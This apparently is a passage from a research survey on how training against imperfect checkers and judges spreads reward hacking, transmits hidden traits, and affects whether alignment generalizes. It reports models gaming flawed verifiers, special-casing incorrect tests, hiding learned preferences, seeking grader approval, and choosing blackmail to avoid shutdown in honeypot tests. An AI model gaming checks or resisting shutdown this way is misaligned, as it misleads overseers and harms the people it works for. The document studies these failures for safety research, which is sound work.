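Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors by introducing them into a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. Their two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the original checker.

| Error in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
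| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects all answers in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

Wrongly rejecting answers did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid whatever caused the rejections. When the checker rejected English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector. Wrongly accepting answers did more harm. When the checker accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about the fiftieth training step. Nearly all attempts then received the same reward, which left the models little to learn from.

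The two keywords had different effects because each came with its own style of answer. Models that learned to write "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly, while models that learned to write "python" produced code-like text and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by comparing the quality of answers that contain a phrase with the average. Common phrases that tended to appear in worse answers led to collapse, while those that tended to appear in better answers led to a plateau.

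Error rates did not predict these outcomes. In one test, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, which halved the range of wrong answers it accepted. Training went worse than when it accepted near misses on both sides, probably because the models learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

To find a better predictor, Arunkumar and colleagues measured before training how often each selector preferred the worse of two explanations and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. Selectors that scored too high did more damage for the same rate of ranking errors. One such selector checked whether the named features were enough to determine the decision but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to name almost every feature, including eight in one case where only three mattered. The selector's score reached 0.940 while true quality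 fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

Another selector used an outdated rulebook with one rule missing. Training against it still raised quality to 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs, about as high as training against the exact score did, because the selector's rankings were nearly correct. The damage varied a lot when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiments with other software, so their measure predicts the kind of failure better than its size.

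*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures in models that answer questions about images. One reward was based only on the form of the output and strongly favoured refusing to answer. After training with it, a much larger model judged 42.6% of the 2-billion-parameter model's answers and 18.3% of the 32-billion-parameter model's to be reward hacking. The share was higher among answers whose reward had risen during training. Yao and colleagues conclude that training created new failures, but some of those answers may already have been bad before it. A comparison with the starting model gives more direct evidence, since 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers had become worse. That figure fell to 26.4% when the reward also included a check against reference answers.

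### How an occasional exploit becomes a habit

Suppose 1% of the base policy's outputs contain a trick that the selector always ranks first. Best-of-16 returns such an output about 15% of the time. The rate stays at 15% as long as the developer doesn't change the policy, and replacing the selector ends the problem. A policy that exactly copies best-of-16 uses the trick 15% of the time even without a selector. If the developer then applies best-of-16 to that policy with the same selector, the rate rises to 92%, and a policy trained on those outputs would use the trick on almost every attempt.

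Real training can make a trick that fools the selector more common than exact copying of the selector's choices would. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to rules, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were wrong, so copying the hint always passed. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the checker would reject. Exactly copying the checker's choices from that mixture would produce half correct answers and half copied hints, and further rounds would not change the balance. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

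The checker gave both kinds of answer the same reward, so the shift came from how the model learned. Moya and colleagues show when this happens in an idealised version of training. Let $G$ be the correct answers, $H$ the wrong answers that pass and $N$ the rejected ones. For each group, $\bar s$ is the direction in which to change the weights to make the group more likely, and $q$ is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. That share grows when

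$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)^{\top}(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G \rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours the trick over correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so a trick that is already common tends to spread faster. In a simpler simulation, accuracy improved when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when half were wrong.

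Because a policy uses the same weights for every prompt, a trick can also spread to prompts on which the selector never rewarded it. Arunkumar and colleagues gave real access-control policies with unfamiliar features to the model that had learned to name too many features. It again named nearly all the features, and it got the highest overall score of any model in that test because the scoring formula happened to favour long lists there. Best-of-n with an unchanged base policy does not spread tricks this way, since a selection on one prompt does not alter the candidates on the next.

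### Does distillation smooth flaws out?

Training might remove a selector's mistakes instead of spreading them. Best-of-n can pick a single strange output that the selector wrongly favors, while a trained policy has to learn behavior that the selector favors across many prompts. If the selector's mistakes have nothing in common, a network shared across those prompts should learn the good qualities the selector rewards without learning its mistakes.

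Several results support this. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. In early tests with artificial errors, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate. Egashira and colleagues found that a rare phrase became rarer during training if it was associated with worse answers, even though the checker accepted every answer containing it. The higher peak that Gao and colleagues found under reinforcement learning may have the same cause, although they did not test this.

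The argument fails when exploiting a selector's mistake is easier to learn than doing the task. Copying a hint takes less skill than replacing every digit correctly, and refusing every question takes less than looking at the picture. Such tricks work on many prompts, so a policy that has to learn something general is more likely to learn them. A larger policy does not reliably help. Yao and colleagues saw less hacking in larger models, but Gao and colleagues found almost the same gap between the selector's score and the gold reward in policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Distillation therefore tends to remove a selector's scattered mistakes and strengthen the ones that a simple habit can exploit.

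A developer cannot tell from the selector's records which kind they have. Moya and colleagues prove that the prompts, outputs and verdicts from training look the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. They propose checking some accepted answers independently and steering training away from the ones that fail. In the digit task, accuracy reached 97.2% when every accepted answer was checked and 95.2% when only a random quarter were.

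Egashira and colleagues switched between the damaged checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker every tenth step repaired most of the harm from errors that had made accuracy level off. For the "python" error, they had to use it every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trick and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

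## Traits the selector never judged

Even a checker that never accepts a wrong program leaves most of each accepted text unjudged. Training on that text with the next-token loss raises the probability of its variable names, comments and reasoning along with the code that passed. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, while a text of a few hundred tokens can carry hundreds of bits. The rest of that information comes from the model that wrote the text and from its prompt.

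When the base policy generates the samples under its usual prompt, training on them does little to change the traits the selector never judged, because the policy already writes that way. These traits matter more when the generator differs from the model being trained, as it did when DeepSeek-R1's developers restarted from the base model. A selector can also introduce traits if a preference unrelated to its task affects which samples it picks.

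### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model can acquire another's preference for owls from lists of numbers. They used the term subliminal learning for the transfer of a trait through training data that carry no visible sign of it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A teacher model receives a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the user's question. The prompt might say, for example, that the model loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards every output that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student, a copy of the same model without the cat prompt, trains on what is left. When asked for its favorite animal, the student may reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

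This is rejection sampling fine-tuning with a format check as the selector. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original number experiments the filter removed 23–38% of the outputs, and each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but in the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B it appeared for only some animals. Code and written reasoning can also carry a trait.

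In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal to paraphrase ordinary text without changing its meaning. Students trained on the paraphrases named that animal up to 19 percentage points more often, even when the text expressed dislike of it. A stricter reading of the content would not have caught this preference.

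In the number experiments, transfer required the teacher and student to share a base model or to behave very similarly. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this, and a simplified version is short. Let the teacher's weights be the shared starting weights plus a small change $\Delta$, and let $J$ hold the derivatives of the model's outputs on the training prompts with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One gradient step on the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and

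$$(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta)\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's change never points away from the teacher's, whatever the prompts are about. The argument fails if the student has different starting weights, because its $J$ is then different. Even with shared weights, the theorem only constrains the direction of the change. The step may be too small to change behavior, or it may miss the part of $\Delta$ that holds the trait.

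A student model often acquires a trait that is related to its teacher's but not the same. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's data changed the probability of 30 possible answers, such as 30 colors. Data from a teacher that favored emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 evaluations, some other answer gained more probability than the one the teacher favored. A developer who tests only for the teacher's known trait could therefore miss most of the change.

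### Two explanations

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the effect to a single direction in the model's activations, the values it computes at each layer. They found this direction by subtracting the average activations under a neutral prompt from those under the trait prompt. Adding the resulting vector to an unprompted model's activations had much the same effect as the trait prompt. When they removed the vector from the prompted teacher's activations while it wrote numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait.

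The vector has an obvious effect on talk about cats and an accidental one on everything else, including digits. The filter removes the talk about cats, but the student can still reduce its loss on the digits by learning the vector, and it then acquires the preference for cats too. Blank and colleagues found that training gave the student a closely aligned vector, and that reversing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of the trait.

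The account also predicts when transfer fails. Of 16 animals tested, four had vectors that never made the untrained model name the animal, and none of those four preferences transferred. Students also learned random vectors from suitably altered teachers, but this produced no recognizable trait. One model's vector did not help predict another model's numbers, which is consistent with the need for a shared base. The account is incomplete, though, because the vector did not reproduce the whole effect in Qwen.

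Nief and colleagues emphasize the training method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction,

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where the rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the correction can use and $\alpha$ sets its size. Subliminal learning was weak at very low ranks, strongest at intermediate ones, and absent when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the wolf after Qwen2.5-7B trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The untrained model's figure was 8.9%.

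| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | Qwen's default | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 22.0 |
| Qwen's default | "You are ChatGPT…" | 16.8 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 15.5 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are ChatGPT…" | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 17.9 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | Qwen's default | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Switching off the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt removed most of the effect for cats and eagles. The student had attached the trait to words that appeared in every training example.

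Blank and colleagues also got the effect only with low-rank training, and found that it needs an optimizer such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. With plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients drowned out the signal. Because full fine-tuning still installed the vector weakly in some of their tests, they think the mechanism is general and low rank makes it strong enough to notice. Calling the effect an artifact is reasonable for the open models but harder to justify for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them.

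A third proposal, from *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), is that digits and animals share a direction because of accidental links in the weights. As that explanation predicts, adding random noise to the weights that teacher and student share made transfer considerably stronger.

### Ten generations

Vo and colleagues repeated the training step ten times. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, then trained the first student, a fresh copy of the original model, on its number lists. Each later student was another fresh copy trained on the previous student's lists. The fine-tuned model mentioned owls in every answer to 20 test questions about animals. The rate was 55.6% in the first student and 21.1% in the tenth, averaged over three chains, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

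These rates come from favorable cases. Across eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, the share of outputs that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, and Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because their share was high. In a chain whose teacher answered mostly in words, few samples passed the filter and the trait disappeared.

The trait also remained in the students when their answers no longer showed it. With the default system prompt removed, the three tenth-generation students mentioned no owls in 180 answers, but their activations were shifted in the teachers' direction on every question. Vo and colleagues added the students' average shift to the original model, again without a system prompt, and it mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers. A behavioral test under a different prompt can therefore fail to detect a trait that the model still carries.

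Imperfect copying should produce this slow decline when no selector favors the trait. Repeated selection spreads a trick that the selector favors, but the format filter did not select for or against the owl trait. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found the same pattern in ordinary text, where personality traits mostly persisted or faded over repeated supervised fine-tuning. However, repeated preference training with DPO could amplify a trait when each round continued from the previous round's model, but not when each round restarted from the base model.

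### Honest answers written under a dishonest prompt

The prompt used for sampling can leave a trait in the data even if the generator and the student are the same model. Researchers tested this in 2025 with GPT-4o-mini on programming problems that each included one incorrect test. A program could pass that test only by special-casing it, which means returning the wrong output the test required for that particular input. The researchers told the model in the system prompt to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and it special-cased the incorrect test in 28% of attempts.

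The researchers drew ten attempts per problem, selected honest ones, and used a language model and their own reading to remove any remaining hacks. They trained GPT-4o-mini on the 146 samples left, without the prompt that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before. When they kept the prompt during training, the same samples made the model hack less often.

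The likely cause is the reasoning that precedes the honest programs. The model mentioned a test case in half of the traces, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it noticed that a test expected 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, considered building a workaround, and then wrote the correct function. Most traces were less suspicious. These traces can be correct at every step, unlike the flawed solutions that an answer check lets through.

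A student that copied the accepted samples exactly would never hack, so the increase depends on the student learning some parts of the samples better than others. Suppose a model's reasoning dwells on the tests in 10% of attempts, and the model hacks in half of those attempts and in 2% of the rest. Its overall hack rate is about 7%. The encouraging prompt raises the share of attempts that dwell on the tests to 50%. After the selector removes every hack, 34% of the remaining attempts still dwell on the tests. If the student learns to dwell on the tests this often but hacks at the same rate as before in each kind of attempt, its overall hack rate rises to 18%.

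By the same arithmetic, hacking would fall in a model that already thinks about tests a great deal. A model that did so in 80% of attempts would hack 40% of the time before the training and the same 18% after it. When the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's samples, hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. In every model, however, training without the encouraging prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

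That last comparison separates the effect of visible content from that of statistical traces. Traces specific to GPT-4o-mini should have had little effect on models with a different base, whereas any model can learn from a remark about a faulty test. Subliminal transfer may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini itself, where it was strongest. Whether the content becomes a new habit depends separately on the change of prompt. The student learns to think about tests unasked when the encouraging prompt is removed, because otherwise such thinking is a normal response to an instruction.

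Critics asked whether the judge had missed some hacks. The researchers had found and removed two or three by hand, and they had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Critics also objected that filtering removes the problems on which hacking comes naturally, so the remaining problems reward talking about hacking without doing it. Drawing ten attempts per problem reduces this bias but does not eliminate it. Finally, critics questioned the claim that training on honest samples caused nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks. The hack-trained model had kept the encouraging prompt, so the comparison changed two things at once.

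The most useful test not yet run would train a model on the programs alone, without the reasoning. If hacking still rose, the reasoning could not be the main way it is passed on. The researchers agreed that this test was worth doing. They limited their claim to this coding task and its multiple-choice variant, and they consider it almost certain that the mechanism does not explain why frontier models hack today.

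### A judge's preference in its choices

A selector writes nothing that the student reads, so any trait of its own has to pass through its choices. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had an unprompted Qwen2.5-7B write five number lists per prompt. A second copy scored each list $c$ by

$$\log p(c \mid \text{prompt that loves cats}) - \log p(c \mid \text{neutral prompt}).$$

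The student then trained on the highest-scoring list, a form of best-of-5 selection with a hidden criterion, while a control student trained on the lowest-scoring one. The first student gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the control did on 70% of questions for cats, 96% for lions and 84% for pandas. A second round of supervised training widened the gap for all three animals, as expected when the selector selects for the trait again each round. With DPO, the gap was larger for cats and lions but shrank in the second round.

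This judge measured little besides the trait, because subtracting the neutral score removes almost everything else. Magistrali and colleagues also tried a judge that stated in text which of two lists it preferred. The results were much weaker and inconsistent, and students trained on the rejected lists often moved further toward the animal than those trained on the preferred ones.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used the judge's full score. Their students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of numbers or invented words, eight at a time. The judge was a copy of the student, either system-prompted or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. The reward was the log probability that the judge assigned to each list, and GRPO used it to update the student for 80 steps. Each run was paired with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred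 a different animal, so that changes common to both would cancel out.

The experiment had 48 settings, combining two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Two settings failed a check on the format of the lists before training. In 17 settings, the student's preference moved toward the judge's animal at a 5% false-discovery rate, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported effects. One more setting came very close to meeting this threshold.

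The shifts were small. For each twin, Kim and Choi measured how far the log-probability of one animal's name had moved relative to the other's. Their measure, $S$, is half the difference between the twins. A value of 0.035 means that the ratio of the two names' probabilities differs between the twins by a factor of $e^{0.07}$, or about 1.07. Across the 18 settings, this difference ranged from about 2% to 18%. The animals that students chose mostly stayed the same. Choices appeared to shift in two of the 12 settings where Kim and Choi sampled answers, but neither result remains statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

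### From a score to an answer

Kim and Choi divide the route from the judge to the student's answers into four stages: emission, absorption, transfer and behavior. Emission means the judge's animal affects how the judge scores the lists. This happened in 45 of 46 settings, for reasons that have little to do with animals. Judges of invented words favored strings with letters from their animal's name, and judges of numbers favored larger or smaller ones.

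Changing the judge's prompt from "You love" to "You hate" the same animal left most of the number bias in place, so the bias seems to come mainly from the animal's name being in the prompt. When the prompt named both animals and only swapped which was liked and which was disliked, emission fell to a fifth or less. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that something in a judge's prompt can leak than that the judge's attitudes can.

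Absorption means that the lists the judge favors are ones that move the student's own preference. For each list $c$, let $d(c)$ be half the difference between the twin judges' standardized scores, and let $k(c)$ measure how far making that list more likely also favors the first animal. The first update then changes $S$ by approximately

$$\eta \sum_i d(c_i)\,k(c_i).$$

If the judges disagree mostly about lists with $k$ near zero, the student doesn't shift. If they favor lists where $k$ has the wrong sign, the student can start to move away from the judge's animal. Across 35 settings, the agreement between $d$ and $k$, averaged over several versions of each judge, correlated with the final shift at 0.49, which makes it a useful predictor but leaves much of the shift unexplained.

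In the transfer stage, these small pushes have to add up over the 80 steps, but they can also reverse because the student's lists and sensitivities change during training. In two settings, Kim and Choi tested whether the difference between the judges caused the shift by giving both twins the average of the two judges' scores. The students changed as much overall as before, but the transfer disappeared.

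The last stage is behavior, where a shift in probabilities changes the student's answer only if it affects the word form the student would use. In one setting with sloths and lemurs, the shift was twice as large as in a similar setting with warblers and slugs, but it did not affect the capitalized singular that begins a direct answer, and the student's choices did not change.

Replacing the judge with a different model stopped the process at the absorption stage. Judges from the other model family still emitted the preference, but they favored different lists, and Kim and Choi established transfer in none of the 46 settings. Larger judges with 8 billion parameters, including some from the student's own family, gave the same result in all 16 combinations tested.

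Kim and Choi then gave judges a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, students had moved toward the judge's trait in four of 12 settings and away from it in two. The choices implied by the students' probabilities shifted by at most one percentage point. A judge that scores text by its probability also differs from the usual judge, which follows a rubric and writes a grade. The weak results with text judgments suggest that the usual judge transfers less of its traits. Coarser scores alone would not guarantee less transfer, since transfer remained intact in the two settings where Kim and Choi replaced the scores with ranks.

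### Remedies

The obvious response to the hacking experiment is to filter the reasoning as well as the outcome, but the benefit is still a prediction. One of the researchers predicted that halving the share of reasoning traces that mention tests would cut the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. The paraphrase results are direct evidence that filtering by content fails for signals that no reader can see.

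A different base model blocks most transfer of traits through number lists, and a different judge blocked it in Kim and Choi's experiments. A different base model does not block transfer through visible content. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that it also does not block transfer through a selector that works on ordinary language. The paper examines a method that scores existing pairs of responses by how much a biasing prompt increases a model's preference for the better one, then keeps the highest-scoring pairs. Training on those pairs passed on the trait even to students with a different base model.

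Keeping the sampling prompt during training lowered hacking in the coding experiment, but this direct evidence comes from a single task. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* instead samples responses under prompts that discourage misbehavior, then trains on them as if the prompts had permitted it. This prevented four learned faults, including special-casing incorrect tests and flattering the user. Because it was tested on more tasks, this is the best-supported remedy for visible habits, although it also reduced the true reward in a run with a strong monitor.

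A related method, inoculation prompting, asks for the unwanted trait during training so that the student is less likely to adopt it as a default. *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025) describes a small test in which the selector rewarded playful and brief answers. The student kept nearly all of the playfulness and almost none of the unwanted brevity. The trait does not vanish, however. In *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025), models trained this way on insecure code behaved well by default, but a system prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought the bad behavior back.

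All of these prompt changes require a developer to suspect a particular trait. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, identified the hidden trait of nearly every student they tested from its weights alone. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, instead have one teacher write several data sets on different tasks and train a separate copy of the base model on each. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ now stands for the matrix of its variation between data sets, the suspected trait lies along

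$$S^{-1}\bar\Delta.$$

Dividing by the variation suppresses skills, because they differ between tasks, and keeps whatever the teacher put into all of its data. Developers can amplify the resulting direction to see what it does, then remove it. Egan and colleagues recovered and suppressed animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B with almost no loss in task performance.

The method returns a direction whether or not a trait exists. It also assumes that the trait is about equally strong in every data set and unnecessary for the tasks. A preference for owls fits these assumptions, but a habit of reasoning about tests probably does not, because programming data would contain far more of it than dialogue would.

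## Whether the selector's alignment carries over to the policy

If a selector accepts only good behavior, and a policy learns to produce what the selector accepts, the policy should behave well even after the selector is gone. This is the main argument for expecting alignment to survive distillation. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend, including where nobody checks. The argument needs four premises:

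1. The selector prefers the right things.
2. The selected samples express that preference.
3. The policy learns the preference and not a stand-in that gave the same results in training.
4. What the policy learned holds on new inputs.

If a premise fails, the selector's good judgment is no longer a reason to expect the policy to behave well. The policy may still do so, perhaps because the base policy already did.

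### What the selected samples can express

Even a good selector has flaws, and overoptimization favors the outputs that the selector overrates. Judging an answer is usually easier than producing it, which may let developers build a selector that is more reliable than the policy. This argument is convincing for arithmetic but less so for moral dilemmas, where the selector may make the same mistakes as the policy.

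Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4 with honeypots, fictional scenarios that give an AI agent a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model misbehaved in 22% of runs. They then generated transcripts of similar scenarios, used a language-model judge to keep only those in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 of them. Misbehavior fell only to 15%. Selecting transcripts by scores from the preference model used in Claude's training worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe this preference model was poor at judging appropriate behavior in such situations.

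The preference model's failure counts against the premise that the selector prefers the right things. The judge's result is a problem for the premise about samples, because every transcript the judge kept was supposed to show good behavior in a situation much like the test. Many of those transcripts ignored the unethical option without giving a reason for rejecting it. Kutasov and colleagues therefore generated new transcripts under instructions such as to be honest or to respect human decisions, and removed the instructions before training.

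| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Transcripts that passed the judge | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, generated under the best instructions | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Developers can therefore put the missing reasons into the samples. But the judge applied the same test with and without the instructions, so the drop from 15% to 3% came from reasoning that it did not test for. Content that a selector does not judge can teach a policy good habits as well as bad ones. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values intended for Claude. Without this step, misbehavior was 19%.

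Models trained on the same samples can also learn different values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, first trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave. Two models that then received identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the specification in those documents. A selector that approved every fine-tuning sample would not influence which of those values a model adopted.

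### Goal misgeneralization

In goal misgeneralization, a policy keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal its developers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

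When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Move right" had earned the same reward as "get the coin" on every training level and was apparently easier to learn. The reward rule was correct both in training and on the new levels, but the policy had not learned it.

Keeping a learned selector might not have fixed this. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent together with a critic, a network that estimates future reward, and the critic had learned its own location-based stand-in for the coin. A program that checked whether the agent had reached the coin would have worked on any level.

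Examples can mislead a model in the same way rewards can. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) prompted the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher with ten dialogues about evaluating expressions such as $j + o - 6$. In every dialogue, the expression had two unknowns and the model asked for their values before answering. When Gopher was then given $6 + 2$, it asked, "What's 6?", even though the prompt told it to answer once it knew all the values. The experiment did not change Gopher's weights, so it is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

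More varied training can separate the intended goal from its stand-in. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun training levels made the agent pursue it much more reliably. In the 2023 paper *CoinRun*, an agent that kept learning on the changed levels without reward information also generalized correctly. The first remedy requires developers to know what to vary, and the second requires access to the new situations. Collecting more accepted answers to the same prompts provides neither that knowledge nor that access.

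### Approval as the stand-in

A policy might learn to pursue the selector's approval instead of what the selector values, even if it is trained on varied tasks, because on every task the good outputs are the ones the selector rewards. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we shouldn't expect this by default. In reinforcement learning, reward updates the network to strengthen whatever computations led to it. If a robot is rewarded for putting trash in a can, its computations at that moment are mostly about trash, so training strengthens its habits of dealing with trash and does not automatically make it value the reward.

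Training that selects for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, including finishing the task. Turner would call an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. Turner's essay covers methods such as PPO, which update a policy without planning ahead. If Turner is right, a policy may come to value the task itself, or it may value something else that came with the reward, as the CoinRun agent did.

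*When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Critics of Turner's essay point to AlphaZero, which plans toward winning, and to language models, which are trained on a great deal of text by people who plan toward rewards. Part of the dispute is over whether "target" means the learning algorithm's target or the trained policy's. AlphaZero's search plans toward a win, while its network alone predicts the search's moves and the likely result. Distillation can therefore remove a program's pursuit of reward along with the search. Turner has since accepted that language models have learned about reward before reinforcement learning begins, which makes it more plausible that training could strengthen thoughts about it.

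*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Training on varied tasks weakens habits that work on only some of them, but thinking about what earns reward helps on all of them. More variety could therefore fix the CoinRun problem but make approval-seeking worse.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether models act on their beliefs about what a grader rewards. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims. One copy learned that graders reward a coding feature $f$ and that another authority, such as the developer, prefers its opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If $G$ is the grader and $D$ the other authority, the measure is

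$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

If the first copy used the feature in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favor.

The gap grew during a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In honesty tests, a late version's behavior depended much more than an early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded. As expected, the gap was also larger in a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack rewards, averaging 86 points compared with 33 for the original model.

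These results do not refute Turner, because the measure cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose. Either motive is a problem for distillation, which removes the selector, because even a perfect grader may not produce good behavior where grading is absent, as Højmark and colleagues point out. Rejection sampling fine-tuning does not include the score in its loss, but it would still strengthen any reasoning about the grader that appears in accepted texts.

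Good behavior in training is weak evidence about motive. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) notes that very different predictions, such as reward-seeking and an almost arbitrary long-term goal, have the same justification, because either motive could produce behavior that training favors. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) adds that identical behavior in training can lead to radically different results in deployment.

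### Trained values in unfamiliar situations

Most of the alignment data for the Claude 4 models, released in 2025, was ordinary chat without tools. Such data had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but Claude 4 sometimes chose blackmail when it acted as an agent in a fictional company. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mostly to gaps in the safety training, which left the model relying on what it had learned from pretraining text, including science fiction about misbehaving AIs.

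*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) separates two assumptions behind such training, that good behavior carries over to new situations and that it carries over when developers put the model inside a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The paper cites an experiment in which standard training from human feedback aligned a misaligned model in chat but not in agentic tasks. It says the usual size of this difference is unknown.

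Training a model on situations close to a test can hide misalignment that appears in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on honeypot scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations far from those scenarios, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. The advice data, which never put the AI itself in a dilemma, generalized better. It nearly eliminated misbehavior in the honeypots, and the model trained on it had the best overall score among the experimental models on a broader set of alignment tests.

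Training on documents can also help. A large collection of texts about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with smaller models, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing aligned actions and another copy on documents about AIs choosing misaligned ones. The first copy did better on multiple-choice questions close to those documents. In more realistic chats, the two copies scored about the same on most tests. On agentic tasks, neither differed significantly on average from a model that had seen no such documents.

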